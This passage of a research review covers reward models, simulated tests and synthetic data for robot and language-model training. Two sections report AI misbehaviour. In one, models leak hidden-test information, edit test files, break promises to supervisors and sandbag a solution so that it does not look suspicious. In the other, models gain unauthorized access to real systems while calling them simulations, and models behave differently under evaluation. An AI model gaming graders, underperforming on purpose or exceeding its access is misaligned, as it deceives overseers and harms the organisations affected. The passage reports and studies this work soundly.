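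In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better robot policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Malik and colleagues found a weak link for language models, where poor reward models gave poor results but benchmark accuracy did not predict success among the decent ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the robot comparison included reward models from early in their training and so covered a wide range of quality.

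### Scoring progress during an attempt

Progress models score each camera image instead of only the final result, somewhat like RECAP's value function. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one on videos from 24 sources without human scores. They assumed that later images in a demonstration show more progress and scored each image by its position, so an image halfway through gets 0.5.

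Elapsed time is a rough measure of progress, because a robot may spend half of a demonstration lining up its gripper. The trained model's estimate was within 0.2 of the time-based label in only 51% of cases, compared with 42% before training. Some of the disagreement comes from the labels' imprecision.

RL in a simulator raised π0.5's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress model as the reward, and to 60.7% with the simulator's own reward, which uses the exact positions of objects. With RoboReward as the judge, the rate fell to 53.4%. RoboReward was trained to score whole episodes, but in this test it had to give a score every ten steps. The ranking is uncertain because the team trained only one policy per judge and results varied by two or three points between test runs.

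The effects were larger on real robots. The policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the progress model scored them. The team gave the best attempts extra weight, cut middling ones short soon after the point where they scored highest, and discarded the rest. They then trained the policy to imitate what remained. For comparison, they repeated the process with scores from Qwen3-VL without the special training. Each success rate is based on 60 trials.

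| Task | Before | Scored by Qwen3-VL | Scored by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stacking a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pulling a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Average | 34.2% | 47.5% | 65.4% |

A poor judge can do a lot of damage in a single round. On the drawer task, Qwen3-VL selected examples that made the policy much worse, although it worked very well on the tissue task. A developer who tested only the tissue task would not have discovered this.

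Another approach compares an attempt with known successes. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives every success a reward of 1 and every failure a reward between 0 and 1. A failure scores higher if a world model's internal representations show that its video resembles a success from the same batch. In the LIBERO simulator, the success rate of a policy that started with one demonstration per task rose from 48.9% to 99.2%. Other RL methods that used only pass-or-fail rewards had reached 97% to 98%, though from different starting policies, so the partial rewards for failures may not account for most of the gain. The method also needs a reliable way to tell which attempts succeeded, which the simulator supplies.

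The comparison can also use the policy's own representations. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose taking the final image of an attempt and turning it into a list of numbers with the vision network that the policy already uses. If $D$ is the average squared distance to the nearest final images from successful demonstrations, the score is

$$s = e^{-D/\tau}$$

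where $\tau$ sets how quickly the score falls. This needs no separate reward model, but nobody has yet shown that it improves a policy. The team has a robot that puts a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials and plans to use it for the test. A cube held just above the container may look almost the same as one inside it, so the score could repeat Gemini's mistake with the monkey.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares movements instead of final images. Its model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, then scores the actual change by its direction and size. A robot that pauses in a promising position gets a low score, whereas a progress model might keep scoring it highly. The paper reports less reward hacking than with progress scores, and better policies, including on real robots.

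### When a model aims at the grader

Language models have also exploited graders in more deliberate ways. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put code that revealed information about hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a case in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution on purpose because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

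Reward-seeking is the broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect from ordinary behavior, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic text to tell the two kinds of model apart.

They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional disagreement. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The team fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same test. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model does $f$ when it has learned that the grader favors $f$ and the developer opposes it, the gap is

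$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party rewards, not how AI models behave, so the model can't get a positive gap by copying behavior from the text.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

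| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew during RL, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but the growth was uncertain on some others.

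A model trained with an exact checker can still favor the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned, through RL on coding tasks, to pass by changing the test files. On one style choice, its average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

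The method usually identified the right party when the team trained models to please a known one, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The documents may also make one party more memorable than the other in ways the team didn't control. Because the o3 versions had no safety training, the 87% figure doesn't describe the model OpenAI released.

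## Do simulated tests predict real performance?

Developers also use simulation to test finished policies. In the best recent studies, simulated tests ranked robot policies in nearly the same order as real tests did, though the simulated success rates were often wrong. Language-model agents usually succeed more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Some models have also mistaken real systems for simulations and acted recklessly on them.

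### What a test needs from a simulator

Testing on real robots is slow because small differences take many trials to detect. A developer needs about 350 trials of each policy to reliably tell one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time. At 50 seconds per trial, those 700 trials take nearly ten hours of robot time for a single task.

A simulator that is too crude for training can still be good enough for comparing policies. Suppose a simulated mug is more slippery than a real one. A policy trained in this simulator may learn to squeeze much too hard. But if two policies learned from real demonstrations, the slippery mug may lower both their scores by a similar amount, so the better policy will still score higher. Simulated scores can differ greatly from real ones and still rank policies correctly, as long as the gap is about the same for every policy.

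Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, use two measures of how well a simulated test does this. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate, with averages $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{S}$ over $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})(R_i - \bar{R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar{S})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}}$$

The correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A simulator that halves every success rate still has a correlation of 1.

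The other measure is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulated and real tests disagree about which of two policies is better, and 0 if they agree. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs where the tests disagree, then averages these values over all policies. If a simulator reverses the order of two policies with real success rates of 80% and 30%, the MMRV is 0.5. If the real rates are 61% and 60%, it is 0.01.

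### MolmoBot's simulated and real scores

*MolmoB0T* compares MolmoBot, the VLA trained only on simulated robot data, with its rivals in both simulation and the real world. The table shows their average scores.

| Policy | Simulated tests | Real tests | Real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10.0% | 39.2% | 29.2 points |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 41.5% | 46.7% | 5.2 points |
| MolmoBot | 64.1% | 79.2% | 15.1 points |

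The order is the same in both columns, so the MMRV is 0. The simulated scores differ from their average by −28.5, 3.0 and 25.6 points, and the real ones by −15.8, −8.3 and 24.2. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{(-28.5)(-15.8) + (3.0)(-8.3) + (25.6)(24.2)}{\sqrt{1477}\,\sqrt{904}} \approx 0.90$$

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even random simulated scores would put three policies in the right order one time in six. The tasks also differed. The simulated average includes picking objects up and placing them next to other objects, while the real test involved putting objects in or on containers.

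Another problem is that MolmoBot and MolmoBot-Pi0 had trained in simulated scenes much like those in the test, but π0.5 hadn't. MolmoBot-Pi0 scored four times as high as π0.5 in simulation, but their scores were close on real robots.

A second comparison in *MolmoB0T* makes this problem clearer. In both a simulated picking test and the real kitchen, the camera is near the robot's shoulder, as in most of π0.5's training data.

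| Policy | Trained in the simulator | Simulated success | Real successes (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 13.5% | 6 |
| π0.5 | No | 18.1% | 19 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Yes | 66.2% | 16 |
| MolmoBot-SPOC, a much smaller model | Yes | 70.4% | 11 |
| MolmoBot with two earlier camera frames | Yes | 91.3% | 22 |
| MolmoBot with no earlier frame | Yes | 92.2% | 26 |
| MolmoBot with one earlier frame | Yes | 93.5% | 21 |

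Here the correlation is only 0.66 and the MMRV is 0.15. The simulated test put π0.5 far below MolmoBot-SPOC, but π0.5 did considerably better in the kitchen. Among the five policies trained in the simulator, the correlation is 0.85. These figures are rough because each policy had 30 real trials, but they suggest that a simulator is more reliable for comparing policies that have had equal exposure to it.

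Even among those policies, simulation can hide the effect of an important design choice. The MolmoBot developers compared a version that outputs target joint positions with one that outputs changes in position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but the version with target positions did much better on the real robot. Training on more classes of objects led to higher scores in simulation but had no clear benefit in reality.

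### Tests in reconstructed rooms

According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER (2024) was the first simulator to show that simulated tests could be useful for manipulation policies trained on real robots. It placed a simulated robot in front of a background copied from real photographs. This only works with a fixed camera, so SIMPLER can't test most current VLAs, which also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Its scores also track the real performance of recent VLAs poorly.

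MolmoBot's developers adapted four SIMPLER tasks to their own robot arm, and π0 and π0.5 failed every attempt. The wording of the instructions was part of the problem. No policy succeeded when told to "put spoon on towel", but some attempts succeeded after the developers changed the instruction to "put the spoon on the towel".

PolaRiS reconstructs a whole room in 3D from a few minutes of video. Its software represents the room's surfaces as many small colored disks, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The software can then render realistic images from any angle, including that of the robot's wrist camera. It also extracts solid shapes for a physics simulator, and another model generates 3D objects from photographs. Building a new test takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time.

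The simulated images still differed enough from real ones to distort the results, so Jain's team briefly trained every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms and tasks. Without this training, the simulated scores were too inaccurate to rank the policies. But the training changes each policy, so the version tested isn't quite the one that will control the robot, and too much of it made the predictions worse again.

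The team compared four VLAs in six real environments and in simulated reconstructions of them. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9, and was 0.81 in the worst environment. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular hand-built simulated benchmark, even though some were good on the real robot and others were poor. The RoboCasa-pretrained model also did well in simulation and badly on real robots, which again suggests that high scores on hand-built tests may not predict real performance.

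In *ReVeal*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how much reconstruction quality matters. They trained three VLAs on each of eight humanoid tasks, using only real demonstrations, and ran 50 real trials for every combination. They then rebuilt each workspace from the same phone video with three methods and ran 50 simulated trials in each version. The objects and the robot's simulated movements were the same throughout, so the differences come mainly from the background.

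| Reconstruction method | Correlation | MMRV | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DGS | 0.773 | 0.235 | 24.6 points |
| PGSR | 0.850 | 0.205 | 15.2 points |
| PGSR-D, the team's own method | 0.960 | 0.102 | 5.0 points |

An average error of 5 points is about what chance would produce with 50 trials each in simulation and reality, so the best version predicted both success rates and rankings. But the correlation covers 24 policy-task pairs, so some of it may only reflect that hard tasks are hard in both settings, which doesn't help a developer choose between two policies for one task.

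The results also suggest a way to check a reconstruction before testing any policy in it. The team compared real photographs that the software hadn't used with simulated images from the same positions. Similarity in the features computed by a vision network predicted how well simulated and real success rates would agree, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for a standard pixel-by-pixel measure.

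Simulated tests can fail to predict real performance when the outcome depends on how an object behaves. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the reconstructed objects or include their real mass and friction. PolaRiS uses default contact settings and covers only rigid objects.

RoboArena, a distributed program of tests on real robots, includes soft objects and complicated contact. PolaRiS's simulated tests, which involve moving rigid objects, cover only a small part of the skills RoboArena tests, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. A policy that is better at moving rigid objects therefore tends to be better overall, at least among the few policies compared. But a simulator without cloth can't show that a new policy has become worse at folding it, so Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick estimates during development, not as a full replacement for real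 tests.

### Tests inside a video model

A world model can generate soft objects and people without anyone having to build them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported a large trial of this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin et al., 2025). The team fine-tuned Google's video model Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will record after a given series of robot movements. They used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, and people judged the resulting videos. The team also ran more than 1,600 real trials.

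The video model ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes but underestimated their success rates. Guo and colleagues' world model had the opposite problem, because it predicted false successes. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction to every world model's scores.

The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a small or large toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to move, then set up the same scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least and the new objects the most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. When it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead.

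Generated scenes are especially useful for tests that would be dangerous to run on a real robot. In one scene, a policy told to close a laptop closed it with a pair of scissors still on it. In another, a policy told to grab a block quickly touched a person's hand. The team reproduced both mistakes on the real robot with props.

The model is least reliable for contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Each test lasts only eight seconds, which is too short for a task like making an espresso. Smaller world models may not be good enough even for short tests. When Jain and colleagues tried the open model Ctrl-World on their six environments, it often generated false events when the robot touched something, and its scores ranked the policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22.

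### Simulated customers

Language-model agents can practice on real software, but many of their tasks also involve a person, whom developers often simulate with another language model. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests about flights or online orders. A language model plays the customer according to written instructions, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

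Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 language models also playing customers. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

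The simulated customers were easier to help than real ones. A person might ask for a return and give only a first name, while a model would supply the full name, email address and order number at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The models also seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions for the role. When the team described the differences to GPT-5 mini and asked it to act more like a person, some habits improved but its overall match to real people got worse.

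A simulated user can also break the rules of the test without affecting the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated user violated its instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful attempts it examined. This matters for training too, because some developers now use simulated users in reinforcement learning.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the customer can change an agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The team then had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the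 time.

The result for the hardest tasks probably overstates the simulator's error. Seshadri and colleagues chose these tasks because the agent had failed each one five times in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would still do that about a third of the time, so some improvement in later attempts was likely whether a person or the simulator played the customer.

Testing with a single simulated customer also misses differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated scores also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

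Both human studies used only one agent, so they show that simulated customers give the wrong success rate but not that they rank agents wrongly. The robot studies tested rankings directly. Zhou and colleagues propose a similar test for agents, which would rank many of them using simulated users and then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Participants in both human studies were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently.

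The automatic score is a separate source of error. In Zhou's study, people judged that 70.6% of the attempts the program marked as failures were successes, and that 33% of those it marked as successes were failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have missed mistakes in the database, but the program also doesn't distinguish a correct refusal from a completed request.

### Mistaking real systems for a test

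A policy may also respond to signs that a situation isn't real, as Wei and colleagues' block-pushing policies seemed to do. A language model can reason in words about whether a situation is real, and its conclusion may affect how it behaves.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

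The models had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, but they discounted or misinterpreted it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Another model decided that it was in a complete copy of the internet, and stopped when it realized its mistake. A third recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to recognize these pieces as signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, so Anthropic attributes the error to reasoning biased toward continuing the task.

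Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that a website or program was fake, and in those cases it was. This behavior became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for it.

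Anthropic's tests before release hadn't shown how serious the problem was. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company later simulated the situation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

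This is evidence that models can recognize a test and may behave differently when they do. If the newer models are more careful when they believe a system is real, the simulated test exaggerates the danger. Anthropic also warns that a model could recognize an evaluation and behave better than it otherwise would, which would make it look safer than it is.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation may not explain its behavior. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident, changing details to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic hasn't reported the same experiment for the newer models. Those models were right that the re-created systems were simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do on real ones.

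## Why did synthetic data work sooner for language models, and will robots follow?

Language models learned from a huge stock of real text before developers gave them much synthetic data, and they could practice on real computers. Robots have little recorded experience to start from, and a simulated kitchen only approximates a real one. Researchers disagree about how much each difference matters. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks robots need a foundation of real data before they can make good use of anything else. Kyle Vedder, a robot learning researcher, expects physics simulators to do for robots what coding and math environments did for language models.

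### Real data first

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine argued that language models can use generated text because they have already learned a lot from real text. Prior knowledge also makes practice productive, so Levine expects robots to imitate real data first and turn to synthetic data and RL later. The experiments on practice support this order, since a policy that always fails learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score.

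Levine also says that experience a model generates itself can help it practice a skill or compare possible actions, but "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". A hand-written simulator does add human knowledge, through the equations a person writes for it. But Levine thinks a good learned model probably contains more knowledge of fine physical detail than a person has, and that knowledge came from real experience.

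Patel asked why robots can't learn from simulators the way pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot uses the simulator with the goal of flying a real plane, whereas a model trained on simulated and real data is just trained to do well on both, like someone who plays a flying game to win.

In the essay "Sporks of AGI", Levine applies similar reasoning to every substitute for real robot data, including simulation, human video and handheld grippers. A substitute teaches useful behavior only where the same action works both in the substitute setting and on the real robot. A more capable model is better at telling the two settings apart, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over to the robot. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but Levine compares this to lobotomizing it, because noticing differences is part of what makes it capable. Levine would use substitute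 data to supplement real data but doesn't expect it to replace real data.

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) supports part of this argument. It reports that skills from human video carried over to robots only after the VLA had been pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and types of robot. But GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task after pretraining on recordings from wearable devices. So substitute data can sometimes come before robot data, perhaps because wearables capture movement better than ordinary video.

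### Practice in simulation next

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Vedder uses the history of language models to predict how robot learning will develop. Language models imitated raw web text until about 2023. Developers then chose the text more carefully and bought expert examples from companies that hire people to write them. Since 2024, language models have also practiced in RL environments, and Vedder says this practice now uses most of the training compute.

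In Vedder's view, robots are still at the imitation stage. Their developers know much more than language-model developers did then, but they have far less data. Vedder thinks imitation alone will leave robots unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting a robot on every new task. The remaining step is RL, and Vedder is highly confident that it will work best in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes.

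Levine and Vedder therefore agree that imitation comes first, but they expect later improvement to come from different sources. Levine wants companies to deploy robots as soon as they can do one useful job, so that the robots improve from experience at work. People nearby have a reason to help, and a badly folded T-shirt is easier to notice and correct than a wrong answer from a chatbot.

Vedder's forecast depends on how closely a simulator matches reality. Coding agents can practice on real software, but robots can learn the same way only if their simulators are accurate enough for each task.

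*MolmoB0T* argues, more optimistically than Levine, that enough variety and scale in simulation can overcome a gap many roboticists had considered unavoidable. MolmoBot's success with rigid objects supports the claim for that kind of task. But MolmoBot learned to recognize objects from ordinary pictures, so it started with real data, though none from robots. ANYmal is a clearer exception to Levine's order, because it learned to walk in simulation without any demonstrations.

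Simulation also requires human work. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal identify this work as the main bottleneck. Before RL can succeed, somebody has to choose what the policy observes, which actions it can take, how to reward it and how the simulation behaves.

General-purpose models may reduce that work. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a researcher who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra camera recordings and movement data from a real robot demonstration. Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and estimated its physical properties. The researcher could then replay the robot's actions in the rebuilt scene, using the physics simulator MuJoCo. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

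### Learned simulators and conventional engineering

Supporters of world models doubt that hand-written physics will ever cover enough of the world. The essay *learned sims* compares today's simulators to computer vision before deep learning, when progress stalled because people had to design each part by hand. It predicts that simulators will stall in a similar way as robots enter more varied places, and concludes that developers will have to train simulators on data.

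More recently, Paxton (2026) wrote in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* that RL has greatly improved how humanoids control their bodies but has yet to give strong results for handling objects, because those tasks are hard to simulate accurately. World models could help, but powerful ones often need too much compute to run throughout RL.

Joseph Amigo and Rooholla Khorrambakht, whose work Paxton presents, divide the job between two models. A large world model $F$ predicts what happens after each action. To improve the action, training also needs to know how a small change in it would alter the result, and a much smaller model $f$ estimates that:

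$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), \qquad \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} \approx \frac{\partial f(s_t, a_t)}{\partial a_t}$$

If the gripper is slightly left of the mug's handle, $F$ predicts the miss and $f$ indicates which way to move. The training program doesn't have to trace the calculation back through the large model, which saves most of the computation. But the method still depends on what $F$ learned from recordings, so if $F$ wrongly predicts that a grip will hold, $f$ will help the policy find that grip.

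Goldberg is less willing to wait for either kind of simulator, accepting that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but asking how long that will take. Goldberg's proposed shortcut is to build robots with conventional engineering, such as planned movements and explicit models of a grasp, and make them reliable enough that customers pay for them. The robots would then record data as they work, as Ambi's sorting machines already do.

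AI may also reduce the work engineers have to do on Goldberg's route. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) discusses systems in which AI does more of the engineering instead of controlling the robot directly. These systems suit jobs where the robot and workspace stay much the same but the objects vary, such as packing groceries. Engineers now have to assemble vision, grasping, planning and recovery software for each such job. If AI did more of this, companies could deploy more kinds of robot and collect more varied data.

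### Can generated data add information?

Levine's claim about made-up experience follows the same logic as the data processing inequality, which limits what a rephrased web page can contain. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $D$ the recordings available for training, and $R$ the rules and measurements in a physics simulator. Together, $D$ and $R$ contain this much information about the world:

$$I(W; D, R) = I(W; D) + I(W; R \mid D)$$

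A world model trained only on $D$ can't produce data with more information than $I(W; D)$. A physics simulator can add the last term, which covers anything in its rules that the recordings don't reveal. For example, a few videos of mugs may not be enough to work out how friction limits a grip, but a programmer can write down the equation and measure the mug's weight. As Levine acknowledges, the limit therefore applies to a world model's imagined attempts but not to a simulator with hand-written physics.

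Language models also get new information from practice, because the programs they run are real. Much of what developers call synthetic data in coding is closer to a robot's attempts in a real kitchen than in an imagined one.

Computation can also be valuable when it adds no information in the strict sense. Suppose a simulator tries 100 grips on a mug and five hold. Given only the 5% success rate, the formula used earlier for pass-or-fail verdicts puts the uncertainty at $H(0.05) \approx 0.29$ bits per grip, or about 29 bits for all 100 if the results are independent. The simulation removes this uncertainty. The equations and the mug's 3D model had already determined every result, but the policy couldn't have computed the results in the moment before a grasp. This is more than rehearsal, because the policy ends up able to do something it couldn't do before.

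The value of a simulated grip depends on how often the simulator is right. Suppose half of all grips would hold a real mug, and the simulator gives the correct result with probability $q$ whether the grip would hold or slip. Each simulated grip then provides $1 - H(q)$ bits of information about the real result, where $H$ is the binary entropy function, while a real trial provides one bit.

| Simulator is correct | Bits per simulated grip | Simulated grips with as much information as one real grip |
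|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.00 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

This calculation assumes that the simulator's errors are independent, but a wrong friction coefficient causes the same mistake in every slippery grip, and a million more attempts would repeat it. Randomizing friction keeps the policy from relying on a single wrong value, but doesn't show what the real friction is.

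ANYmal needed both hand-written physics and a few minutes of real measurements of its motors. Levine therefore has to accept that a simulator can teach a robot things its recordings don't contain. Vedder's argument and the one in *MolmoB0T* have to allow for some facts that can only be measured on the robot itself.

### Does hiding the difference weaken a policy?

Wei and colleagues' block-pushing experiments came close to testing Levine's lobotomy claim. Hiding the visual differences between the two settings slightly lowered success when their physics differed, but helped when the physics was the same. Levine's warning therefore seems right when the settings call for different actions, but hiding the differences can help a lot when the same action works in both, as it did for James and colleagues' grasping robot.

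Those policies were much smaller than current VLAs, and Levine's prediction is about what happens as models become more capable. A reader of Levine's essay suggested testing this prediction directly by training VLAs on increasingly synthetic data, measuring whether their performance drops, and checking whether more realistic simulation prevents the drop.

TUCO partly answers the pilot comparison by choosing the simulated demonstrations that make success at the real task more likely, and this greatly improved real-world success. Levine told Patel that such an explicit method might be unnecessary, because a strong foundation model would learn to use simulated data well without it. But he also said that any such method depends on being able to train for the real task, and TUCO needed ten successful real attempts.

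### General-purpose models as robot policies

Vedder's main example of robots following language models is Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. People soon found that it could control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and produced a good likeness by its fifth attempt.

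Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. At each turn, Astra received images from three cameras and the robot's current position, then wrote a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software, rather than a trained robot policy, turned the target into joint movements and carried them out.

The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5 (the best of 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard at the time) and GPT-5.5 (an earlier OpenAI model).

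| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies didn't have, so its small overall lead may not reflect greater skill. The differences between types of task are more informative. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no robot policy succeeded in even 1%. But Astra never managed to insert tubes into a rack, a task DM0.5 completed in 59.3% of attempts.

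Tests on real robots show the same pattern. According to Huxiu, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra reliably picked up and placed objects but succeeded in only 40% of real attempts overall. On simulated tasks that require precise alignment and turning, it succeeded 11.1% of the time.

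Astra does better when other software handles the difficult movements. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it succeeded in 110 of 167 humanoid trials with a ready-made controller for the robot's body. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 48% success on part of RoboDojo when Astra worked with π0.5.

Speed and cost are further obstacles. The same evaluation needed 250 calls to Astra for 30 seconds of robot locomotion. The calls averaged about 40 seconds each, nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to pause the physics repeatedly during that time. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) puts the cost of Astra's computing at about $5 for one attempt on a real two-armed robot. That can be more than ten times the cost of the robot and its operator, which the earlier estimate put at less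 than 50 cents per attempt.

### Did Astra have robot training?

Researchers often call Astra's robot control "zero-shot", but this does not necessarily mean that it had no robot training. Vedder states that OpenAI pretrained Astra on first-person human video and teleoperation data, and credits this training for its ability to control robots. *JustRUA* (2026), however, describes work of this kind as using a general-purpose model that "receives no robot training at all". Zhang and colleagues claim only that nobody fine-tuned the model for their evaluation, which is compatible with either account.

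OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* lists more than a million hours of video and more than a billion images, some of them synthetic. Those entries don't settle the question, because publicly available video can include recordings of robots.

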